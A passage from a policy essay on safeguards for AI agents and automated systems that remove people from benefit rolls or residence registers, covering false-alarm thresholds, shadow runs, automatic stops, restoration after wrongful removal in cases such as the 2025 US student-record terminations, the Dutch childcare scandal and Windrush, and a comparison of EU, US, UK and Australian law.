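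Monitoring many groups produces false alarms. If an office compares 50 groups every week and each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it will get about 130 a year, and staff will soon learn to dismiss them. A stricter threshold, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm per comparison, would reduce this to two or three a year but miss some smaller faults. A sensible compromise is to check 20 files when a group crosses the looser threshold and halt removals for that group when it crosses the stricter one.

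### Shadow runs and small first batches

A shadow run can find an agent's faults before they harm anyone. The agent works through the real queue and saves its decisions in a separate file that no other system can read, while officials decide the same cases without seeing its answers. Investigators then examine every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, since the agent and the officials may have made the same mistake. After three months, they look for evidence that the people the agent would have removed are alive. Payroll records can still provide it because nobody has lost a job as a result of the test. American states could do something similar during the Medicaid grace period.

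HMRC's pilot suspended real payments, so it was not a shadow run, but it did test how people respond to a letter, which a shadow run cannot do. An office therefore needs a small first batch of real cases as well as a shadow run, with benefits continuing while people reply. It might begin with 100 cases, then take 300, 1,000 and 3,000, starting each batch only when it has resolved nearly all of the last one. If each batch took six weeks, the fourth would start after 18 weeks.

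HMRC restarted in this spirit, but it must have sped up considerably before it knew most of the results. At the weekly limits it set in March and April 2026, it would have opened about 1,750 enquiries by 27 July, but it opened almost 4,100. The faster pace is still much less dangerous than the expansion of September 2025, because families now have time to answer before their payments stop.

### Automatic stops for a fast agent

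An agent handling 3,000 cases an hour could have finished HMRC's first rollout in about eight hours, before any letters arrived. Calls, replies, appeals and signs of life would all have come too late. A fast agent therefore needs automatic stops, which are preset limits that halt further removals until people have investigated. These limits have to use data the software already has, and they should be built into the program that updates the register, where the agent cannot change them.

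Suppose an agent reads 3,000 files an hour for eight hours a day and normally proposes removal in 2 per cent of them. That makes 480 proposals a day, which 20 officials can review at 15 minutes each.

| Automatic stop | Example threshold | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 640 proposals, the most the officials can review | Any fault that greatly increases removals |
| Share of files that end in a proposal | 25 in any block of 500 files, compared with the usual 10 | A misread rule or a broken data feed |
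| Empty searches | Twice the usual share of payroll searches with no result | A missing or renamed data source |
| One place or group | Five times its usual share of the day's proposals | A data gap that affects one region |
| Test records | Any proposal to remove an invented resident who should stay | A known trap, such as a subtenant with no electricity account |

If a fault made the agent propose removals in 10 per cent of files instead of 2 per cent, the second stop would typically act after about 250 files, or five minutes. Without any fault, chance would trigger it about once every two years. But if a fault raised the share only to 2.5 per cent, the stop would take about four working weeks on average to act, and the agent would by then have proposed about 2,400 wrongful removals. A weekly check of randomly chosen proposals would probably catch this fault in its first week, because one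 proposal in five would be wrong.

Test records work best against faults that someone has anticipated. If an agent misreads the rule for subtenants, one invented subtenant will expose the error every time. But if it makes random errors in 1 per cent of files, a test with 20 invented residents will miss the problem about 82 per cent of the time. The office should add a test record after every successful appeal, so that the same fault cannot return unnoticed.

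The registry should also wait before sending changes to other offices. The Social Security Administration's software copied death dates overnight, which left almost no time to catch a mistake. If the registry held each day's removals until staff had checked a sample, it could cancel a bad batch before any bank or employer saw it.

Managers who are behind on their targets will want to restart a paused system quickly. Australia's Department of Human Services paused Robodebt in January 2017 to fix problems with how recipients experienced it, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The scheme resumed after the Ombudsman mistakenly cleared it that April, with income averaging still in place. An office should restart only after a new random sample falls within the agreed limit, and the person who approves the restart should not be responsible for the savings.

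## Restoring status after a wrong removal

Restoration means putting a person back in the position they would have held without the wrongful removal, in every system that acted on it. An office that calls a removal "reversible" may mean only that it can undo the change in its own database, which takes seconds. Reversing the effects in downstream systems takes as long as the slowest of those systems, and repairing the harm to the person's life may take years or be impossible.

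The registry corrected Ani Petrosyan's entry 14 weeks after recording her as departed, but several effects listed in her dependency table, such as the lapsed permit and the lost job, don't reverse by themselves. If the authorities had deported her, she would probably have lost her home too. If they had taken her daughter into care, the girl might have settled with another family. A correction also can't help someone who has died after losing their health cover.

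### American student records in 2025

In spring 2025 the United States terminated the records of thousands of foreign students, then reactivated them within about a month. A visa lets a student enter the country, while F-1 status lets them stay and study. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), tracks that status in a database called SEVIS, which universities also use.

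In March, DHS began comparing the names of just under 1.3 million students with a national crime database, which includes people who were arrested but never charged, and even missing persons. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025) contains testimony about the process from Andre Watson, a senior DHS official. Software ran the names in batches over two to three weeks and produced more than 16,000 hits. Staff checked whether both records described the same person, then sent just over 6,400 names to the State Department.

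According to emails about one batch, Watson sent the State Department 735 names late in the afternoon of 1 April. The next afternoon the department returned two lists. It asked DHS to terminate the SEVIS records of the students on one list, who had no valid visa, and asked how DHS wanted it to prioritise revoking the visas of those on the other. Fifteen minutes later a DHS division chief told staff to terminate the records of everyone on both lists.

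Watson said staff had reviewed the hits case by case. *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, notes that it is unclear whether this review spared anyone. The court documents describe automated matching followed by human decisions, and none mentions an AI agent.

The matching was accurate, with only 23 false matches later found by the government, or about 0.4 per cent if all of them were among the 6,400. The fault was in the rule applied to the matches. Under federal regulations, a crime breaches student status only if the student is convicted and the crime is a violent one that could bring more than a year in prison. Akshar Patel, whose case led to the hearing, had a dismissed reckless-driving charge, which he had already told the government about at least twice.

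Whoever terminated Patel's record chose "failure to maintain status" from a drop-down menu. The government's lawyer admitted that this was not necessarily the right choice and guessed that the person had picked it because no other option had a text box for details. Yet DHS's website told students with that kind of termination to apply for reinstatement or leave the country immediately.

By 10 April, the government had terminated more than 4,700 student records in SEVIS, according to Campus Safety's *Trump Administration Restores Thousands of International Student Visas* (2025). Judge Sooknanan's *Memorandum Opinion* cites an official's estimate of about 5,500 terminations between January and early May, compared with about six in 2024. The government argued that a termination was only a red flag and that the students were still lawfully present. Sooknanan rejected this argument in March 2026,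 noting that the State Department's manual calls SEVIS "the definitive record" of student status.

#### What reactivation left behind

Students filed more than 100 lawsuits, and judges in more than 50 of them ordered temporary reversals, according to a Politico count quoted by Common Dreams. On 25 April the government announced it would reactivate the records. The reactivation included students who had not sued, according to a government filing quoted in Documented's *Flawed Data Sharing With FBI Led To Mass Legal Status Revocations*. By then some students had left the country and others had gone into hiding, as the Los Angeles Times' *ICE is reversing termination of legal status for international students* (2025) reports.

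In *Preliminary Injunction Order*, Judge Hayden (2025) describes what happened to five Rutgers University students and a recent graduate whose records were inactive for about 20 days. The graduate's employer fired the graduate. One student lost a research post with a $40,000 annual stipend, and another lost time-sensitive cancer research on mice because they could not enter the lab. A student missed the waiting list for teaching jobs and so lost the chance of one that autumn.

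ICE said it had restored the records from the original date, with no gap. But its software could not delete a record's history, so each record still listed a termination after a "criminal records check". University officials could see that entry, but not the note ICE could add about the restoration. Hayden ordered ICE to restore the records from the original date and to impose no consequences for the old termination. She did not order ICE to delete the damaging text, because she lacked evidence about what the software could do.

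The visas were a bigger problem. The State Department had revoked more than 3,000, and Sooknanan found that it had apparently done nothing to restore them. Students could stay, but any who left the country would need a new visa to return, and no court could review a refusal.

The government argued that reactivation had ended the lawsuits. Courts almost unanimously disagreed, according to *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026), in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in July that ICE had not eradicated the effects of the termination. A nationwide order still bars the government from undoing the reactivations, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump*. AIP reports that mass terminations have not resumed. The students sued under a law that does not provide damages, so they could not recover a lost stipend by winning.

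### The Dutch recovery operation

The Netherlands has spent years trying to repair the harm its childcare benefit scandal did to parents. By the end of 2025, the authorities had assessed every parent's application, according to a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Every recognised victim received at least €30,000, and the average was €40,400.

Parents who lost more than this can claim further damages. By 1 June 2026 the authorities had received more than 20,000 such claims and expected more, according to a letter on the government site Officiële bekendmakingen. In March the government expected the whole operation to cost at most €11.6 billion and aimed to finish it at the end of 2027, according to answers to parliament reproduced on berthub.eu. That is about €265,000 for each of the 43,753 parents recognised by the end of 2025, although the money also pays for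 debt relief, help for children and administration.

The end date is now in doubt. In an October letter, reproduced in 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), State Secretary Palmen blamed the slow handling of parents' objections to their assessments and of claims for further damages. The foundation SGH, one of the organisations handling these claims, settles about 300 a month and needs to settle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At the required rate, SGH would settle about 10,000 claims between October 2026 and the end of 2027, but at its current rate those claims would take until the summer of 2029.

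In *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, the MP Moinat (2026) cites a newspaper report that parents wait 180 days before SGH takes up their claim. Palmen has set up a task force to add capacity.

Some of this delay arises because certain losses are hard to establish. The tax authority's files show how much it reclaimed from a mother, so refunding her is fairly simple, but no file shows whether she would otherwise have kept her job, her house or her marriage. The authorities can investigate each claim closely, which is slow, or pay everyone a fixed sum, which gives some people too much and others too little. The Dutch authorities now do both, one after the other.

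The number of people with claims may also grow. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a set of questions to the government by the MPs Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026). Payment cannot give families back the years they spent apart, whatever caused the separation. Statistics Netherlands found that more than 1,600 children of affected parents had been placed in care, though its comparison with similar families did not show that the scandal had made this more likely.

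### Windrush and the record that never existed

In Britain's Windrush scandal, the Home Office often had no record that people had ever held the status they were losing, whereas ICE and the Dutch tax authority had records of what they had taken away.

These people had come from the Caribbean and other Commonwealth countries, many of them as children. The Immigration Act 1971 let those who had settled in Britain by the start of 1973 stay permanently, but the Home Office did not give all of them documents or keep a list of who they were. This mattered much more once the government tightened employers' checks and made landlords and banks check people's status too. Someone who had arrived as a child then had to prove 40 years of residence, and officials often asked for at least one document for every year.

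The Home Office had also destroyed old landing cards in 2010. The cards could have helped some people prove when they arrived in Britain, which was often the hardest thing to prove, although, as the Home Office later said, they could not have proved that anyone had stayed.

Hubert Howard came to Britain from Jamaica in 1960, aged three, and lost his job in 2012 because he could not prove his status. He became a British citizen in 2019 and died weeks later, before receiving any compensation. The Home Office also identified 83 people it might have wrongly removed from the country. By November 2018 it knew that at least 11 of them had died.

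In April 2018 the Home Office set up a team to help people find evidence in tax, benefits and other government records. The Home Office should have searched those records before asking anyone for old payslips. The compensation scheme, which opened a year later, again asked people to document their losses. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee reported in 2021 that, after two and a half years, fewer than 6 per cent of an estimated 15,000 eligible people had received a payment and 23 had died without one.

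An office that failed to keep a record should not treat the missing record as evidence against the person. It should accept school photographs, witnesses and a consistent account unless it has specific evidence to the contrary. A few people will probably exploit this, but the limits on grants suggested earlier would contain the harm. An AI agent could help by searching scattered archives.

### Designing a removal that can be undone

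An office needs a way to restore people's status before it removes anyone. When it closes a record, it should keep the old entry and the evidence for at least as long as the person can appeal. The removal should take effect only after the time to appeal has passed, so that the office has nothing to undo if the person objects before then.

Every action that an agent can propose also needs its own undo, which the office has tested.

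| Action | Undo | What the undo cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Change a status | Restore the old value from its original date | Decisions that others made in the meantime |
| Inform another office | Send a numbered correction and wait for confirmation | Copies that office has passed on |
| Stop a payment | Pay the arrears with interest | An eviction over unpaid rent |
| Send a removal letter | Withdraw it by letter, phone and text | A journey the person has already made because of it |
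| Delete a document | Recover it from the hold | Anything deleted after the hold ends |

Staff can test an undo in the test copy they used for the dependency table. They remove an invented resident, restore her, and compare every downstream record with its state before the removal. If her driving permit is still lapsed, the undo has failed. The agent should not be able to propose an action until the undo for that action passes.

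The registry needs confirmation that each correction has been made, because small failures add up. Petrosyan's "departed" entry had eight downstream effects. If each system handles a correction properly 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all eight will be right for only about 66 per cent of people. Each office should reply with the new value in its own record and confirm that it has sent the correction to anyone it gave the wrong information. The registry should keep the case open until it has every reply, telephoning if necessary.

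The American case also shows that restoring someone's status can conflict with the audit trail, which has to keep a record of the wrongful removal. The solution is to keep that trail separate from the record other offices see. A university, bank or employer should see only that the person has held their status since the original date, while auditors and the appeals body can see the full history.

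### Capping removals at what the office can repair

An office should never remove more people at once than it could restore if things went badly. The largest safe batch is

restorations per week × weeks allowed for repair ÷ possible wrongful share.

Suppose an office can restore 200 people a week, allows four weeks to correct wrong removals, and thinks that up to 20 per cent of its removals could be wrong. It could restore 800 people in that time, so it should remove no more than 800 ÷ 0.20 = 4,000 in one batch. If up to 5 per cent could be wrong, the cap would be 16,000. At 60 per cent, roughly the share in HMRC's first Child Benefit rollout, it would be about 1,300. HMRC suspended payments to about 14,400 eligible families, and this office would need 72 weeks to restore that many.

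The wrongful share in the formula should be a pessimistic estimate. If staff check 100 removals chosen at random and find 12 errors, the true share could be as high as about 20 per cent, so the office should use 20 per cent.

The capacity to restore status depends on the slowest necessary step. If each week the registry can correct 200 entries but the immigration office can reinstate only 50 permits, the cap falls to 1,000. ICE could reactivate thousands of student records in days, but each student with a revoked visa needed a new one from a consulate.

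The office also has to leave time between batches. If it removed 4,000 people every week and 20 per cent of the removals were wrong, then after ten weeks it would have wrongly removed 8,000 people and restored at most 2,000. The last of the other 6,000 would wait another 30 weeks.

The calculation assumes that the office finds every error immediately, which it won't, so the cap should be lower. An office that finds 20 per cent of its removals are wrong should stop removing people even if it is under the cap, because being able to repair 800 wrongful removals does not make them acceptable.

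### What the law should guarantee

The law should require restoration from the original date, because many rights depend on unbroken residence. Suppose a country grants citizenship after ten years of residence, and Petrosyan has been a resident since 2019. With full restoration, she qualifies in 2029. If her new permit counts only from the day it is issued in August 2027, she waits until 2037. The first permits for Slovenia's erased residents had this limit.

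It should also make the group remedy for software faults compulsory, so that nobody affected has to apply. The registry could use its audit trail search to restore all 2,450 people's entries overnight, then work through the consequences for 200 people a week, which would take about 12 weeks.

The office should first send a fixed payment automatically, so that people can pay their rent while it works out what else it owes them. They should then be able to claim for larger losses, such as lost wages, medical bills and legal costs. Refunding the money the office took, as Australia did after Robodebt, is not enough. The office should also write to the person's employer, landlord or bank to say that it made the mistake.

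### Whether easy reversal makes officials careless

Officials who know they can undo a removal may take less care over it. The formula for the burden of proof seems to justify this, since it requires less certainty when a wrongful removal does less harm. Under the formula, an office that considers a wrongful removal nine times as harmful as wrongly keeping someone must be 90 per cent certain before removing anyone. If the office believes that easy reversal has reduced the harm to only twice as much, it needs to be only 67 per cent certain.

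This is a real risk, but the reasoning includes only the harm that the office can undo. The Rutgers students got their records back after about 20 days, but the cancer research on mice was lost. An office should estimate the harm from what restored people actually lost, and pay their compensation from the budget that benefits from the removals. At an average of €2,000, 800 wrongful removals would cost it €1.6 million. Each wrongful removal should also count as an error towards the agreed limit, even if the office corrects it the same day.

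Making removals hard to undo would not make officials careful. Slovenia and the Home Office had no quick way to restore people's status, and both still took away people's rights.

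## Which safeguards the law already requires

The European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each require some of the safeguards described so far, but none requires all of them for both benefits and legal status. The EU has the most detailed AI law, but most of the relevant duties don't start until December 2027. Until then, people depend largely on older rules about data protection, benefits and fair hearings.

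### What the EU counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024) places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists by use in Annex III. Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Point 7 includes AI used to assess the risk posed by someone who has entered a member state, or to help examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits.

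The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list as exhaustive. Under the draft, adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the list. AI that flags benefit applications for a caseworker to investigate, as Michigan's does, would therefore be high-risk in the EU.

The list does not include population registers, civil registers, electoral rolls or decisions to end someone's citizenship. An agent that only keeps addresses up to date probably does not count as high-risk, even if one wrong "departed" entry ends a residence permit overnight. Point 7 also refers to applications for residence permits, which plainly covers renewals but may not cover withdrawing a permit from someone who has not applied for anything.

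A register agent could still fall under the list in two ways. Point 7 may apply if the agent gives a foreign resident a risk score or flag that can influence a decision on their stay. The draft guidelines also treat linked components as one system if the provider intends them to serve a listed purpose together. For example, an agent that marks a resident as "departed" and a fixed program that then stops their child benefit could count as one system if an authority commissioned both to manage benefits. If a separate benefits office merely reads the register, the registry can argue that it never intended the agent for that use. The registry should apply the high-risk duties anyway, because the resident loses just as much.

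#### The exemption for narrow tasks

A provider, usually the developer, can decide for itself that a listed system is exempt because it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects departures from past decision patterns or prepares for an assessment. Sorting documents into fixed folders or marking exact duplicates can qualify. The European Commission's *Essential Services* adds translating applications and summarising medical reports, if the caseworker still has to review the relevant information in those reports. A tool that recommends an outcome does not qualify.

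The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects of someone, including their location or movements. An agent that searches Ani Petrosyan's payroll and electricity records to judge whether she has left the country is profiling her.

Some exempt tasks can do more harm than they appear to. The draft guidelines suggest that a tool that detects incomplete forms and starts returning them to applicants could be exempt. But many procedural removals begin when an office considers paperwork incomplete, and someone could lose their permit if the tool wrongly rejects their form just before a deadline.

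Outsiders will also find it harder to check these exemptions, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed the summary of providers' reasons from the registration form. Providers must still register exempt systems and document their reasons, and authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

#### What the duties are and when they start

| Duty in the AI Act | What it requires | What it leaves out |
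|---|---|---|
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The system records events automatically, and the provider and the office keep the logs they control for at least six months | The exact rule and evidence behind each removal |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Trained people with authority can understand, override and stop the system | A minimum time for each case |
| Rights assessment (Article 27) | A public body describes who could suffer harm, how, and what it will do about it before first use | Approval by an outside body |
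| Information (Article 26) | The office tells people that it uses high-risk AI in decisions about them | Advance warning of a particular loss |
| Explanation (Article 86) | A person can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were | Any pause in the decision while they ask |

Six months is too short. With delays like those at the British immigration tribunal, an office could lawfully delete the logs before the hearing.

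These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The July regulation moved the first four to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Article 86 formally kept its earlier date, but it depends on the high-risk classification, which the regulation also postponed, so people probably cannot use it until December 2027.

Systems already in use by December 2027 generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The extra time covers every installation of the same type of system, so if one registry starts using an agent in November 2027, others could install the same agent in 2029 and still have until August 2030. It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside an agent would count as a significant design change, but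 it should, because a new model needs fresh tests.

### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to both AI and simple software. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions exist for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Public offices mostly rely on the last exception, which requires the authorising law to contain suitable safeguards.

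The EU's Court of Justice has made it harder for an office to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an official click "approve". In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank refused someone credit after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the person could not get an explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA had not formally decided anything.

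The same reasoning could apply to an agent's recommendation. Officials who approve nearly every removal after 41 seconds, as Moreau did in Petrosyan's case, are drawing strongly on the agent, while officials who often investigate and disagree probably are not. *SCHUFA* concerned private credit, so a registry could try to distinguish it. Even so, an office should keep records of its reviewers' overrides and review times as evidence of whether they draw strongly on the agent.

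In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. Petrosyan could use this ruling to ask whether a payslip under the spelling "Petrossian" would have changed the outcome.

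Article 22 may itself change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording it, in a separate package from the AI amendments.

### Federal rules in the United States

Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, set the current rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memo defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or access to services. It presumes that AI is high-impact when agencies use it to decide whether people still qualify for benefits, to detect fraud or to assess immigration risks.

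Agencies must test these systems, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff and provide human oversight. They must also offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal, but only "when appropriate". The memo does not require the appeal to come before a person loses benefits or legal status. It also creates no rights for the public, so a person who gets no review cannot sue under it. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, and small pilots are exempt.

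Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and retired or rolled back four others. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. The State Department's inventory listed no appeal process for either of its remaining high-impact uses. The Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, and Health and Human Services had posted no updates, though they may still have carried out the practices.

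#### Why state systems may fall outside

The memo covers AI used by federal agencies or on their behalf. States run SNAP and Medicaid with their own software, so the memo probably does not cover tools like Michigan's, even though the federal government pays for much of the benefits. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *HHS Public Benefits and AI* (2024) advised states on notices, testing and appeals, but called its recommendations "not mandatory". President Trump has since revoked the executive order behind that plan.

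States still have to follow each programme's rules and the Constitution, including the hearing rules from *Goldberg* and *Mathews*. Medicaid generally requires ten days' notice and continues coverage if the person asks for a hearing before the coverage ends. But a state can skip the advance notice when it does not know where someone is, which could include a resident whose post keeps coming back. SNAP also continues payments during an appeal, but only until the household's current approval period ends. After that, a family wrongly refused recertification gets no payments while it appeals.

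An older law, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, comes closer to what this kind of system needs. Agencies that use certain matches with federal records must usually verify the result independently before cutting a federal benefit. They must also tell the person what they found and give them time to contest it. The law protects only citizens and permanent residents, and it doesn't cover legal status.

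### Britain and Australia

Britain has relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Offices may now make most significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention, but all of these safeguards can come after the person has already lost their legal status or benefits.

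The new rules apply only to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what that means. The rules might therefore have done little for the families in the Child Benefit match, since HMRC says its staff suspended the payments.

The Australian government accepted all of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations in November 2023, some only in principle. The recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. The government consulted on the framework a year later. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change will require organisations and federal agencies to disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they use computer programs to make or substantially assist. Someone reading such a policy during Robodebt might have learned that software was involved,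 but not that it was averaging their income.

### Nationality and statelessness

The 1961 Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness bars states from taking away someone's nationality if this would leave them stateless, with exceptions such as fraud. It also requires a fair hearing before a court or another independent body. The United States, India and the United Arab Emirates have not joined. The convention protects citizens, so it would not help a foreign resident like Petrosyan.

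A lost record does not by itself end a person's nationality. But the 1954 convention on stateless persons defines a stateless person as someone whom no state considers a national under its law. The UN refugee agency reads this as covering how officials treat people in practice, so someone whom every office treats as foreign because their birth record was deleted may count as stateless.

In *Tjebbes* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Dutch rule under which some dual nationals automatically lost their citizenship after ten years abroad. It allowed such rules, but only if authorities can examine the consequences for each person and, where necessary, restore citizenship from the date it was lost. In *Kurić*, the European Court of Human Rights protected long-term residence as part of private and family life.

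### How the safeguards compare

In this table, "required" means that a rule already in force covers both benefits and legal status without broad exceptions. No entry meets that standard. CFR is the US Code of Federal Regulations.

| Safeguard | EU | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before loss | Partly: right to be heard when authorities apply EU law | Partly: Medicaid (42 CFR 431.211), SNAP (7 CFR 273.13) | Partly: common-law fairness; citizenship (British Nationality Act 1981, s. 40) | Partly: visa cancellations (Migration Act 1958, s. 119) |
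| Suspensive appeal | Partly: asylum cases (Regulation 2024/1348, Art. 68) | Partly: Medicaid (42 CFR 431.230), SNAP (7 CFR 273.15) | Partly: refused renewals of immigration permission (Immigration Act 1971, s. 3C) | Partly: officials may continue benefits (Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, s. 131) |
| Real human review | Partly: GDPR, Art. 22 | Partly: federal agencies (M-25-21, s. 4(b)) | Partly: on request (UK GDPR, Art. 22C) | Partly: benefits, on request (Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, s. 129) |
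| Log | Absent until December 2027, then partly (AI Act, Arts. 12, 19 and 26) | Partly: traceability "where possible" (M-25-21, s. 4(b)) | Partly: law enforcement only (Data Protection Act 2018, s. 62) | Absent, apart from general record-keeping |
| Early monitoring | Absent until December 2027, then partly (AI Act, Arts. 26 and 72) | Partly: federal agencies (M-25-21, s. 4(b)) | Absent as a specific duty | Absent as a specific duty |
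| Full restoration | Partly: GDPR, Arts. 16, 19 and 82 | Partly: Medicaid (42 CFR 431.246), SNAP (7 CFR 273.17) | Partly: UK GDPR, Arts. 16, 19 and 82 | Partly: corrections (Australian Privacy Principle 13) |

Under the GDPR, an office must correct inaccurate data. It must also tell everyone it sent the data to, unless doing so is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Petrosyan could use this rule to make the registry contact the immigration office and the insurer, but it would not oblige the bakery to rehire her.

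### What the rules miss

Both the AI Act and the American memo exclude software that only follows rules written by people, so they probably would not cover Robodebt's averaging or the clerks' transfers in Slovenia. An office could avoid the new duties by replacing an agent with a cruder program that removes more people. Rules based on the size of the loss, like Medicaid's, do not create that incentive.

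Safeguards are also weaker in security and migration, even though mistakes there can end in detention or deportation. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, and it hides registrations of migration systems from the public. AI components of the EU's large border and visa databases that are in place before August 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply. The American memo excludes national security systems, and Britain can withhold personal data when disclosure would harm immigration control. In the United Arab Emirates, the federal data protection law does not cover government bodies, so it gives residents no rights over how a government AI agent handles their records.

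Some secrecy is reasonable, because explaining exactly how a system detects forged passports would help forgers. But this does not justify hiding from a resident the returned letter and failed payroll search that led to her removal. An independent judge could see the few details that are sensitive.

A government can also change the law. In 2025 the British Parliament passed an Act that keeps an order removing someone's citizenship in force after they win an appeal, until any further appeals are over. Ministers argued that a dangerous person might otherwise return before then, but the Act also delays restoring citizenship to people who a judge has ruled were wrongly stripped of it. Even a perfect log would not protect people from such a law, because it would only show that officials had followed it correctly. Only constitutional courts, international courts and voters can do much about the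 law itself, although in Slovenia the voters rejected the remedy.

### Do more duties slow useful services?

Each new duty takes staff time, which can delay benefits for people waiting for them. The European Union cited a heavier compliance burden than expected when it postponed its rules. The AI Act also treats a tool that can only grant benefits as high-risk, like one that can revoke them. The European Commission reasons that an office may later reclaim a benefit it granted by mistake. That is a fair concern, but requiring the same paperwork as for an agent that stops payments may lead an office to abandon a tool that would have approved thousands of simple claims.

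Lawmakers could reasonably reduce the duties for systems that can only grant or renew status or benefits, if they also stop offices from reclaiming money that people received in good faith because of the office's mistake. The case for reducing the duties is much weaker for systems that can remove people. An office does not need a European technical standard to send a letter, save the evidence or wait for an appeal, and people who are still entitled gain nothing from a faster removal.
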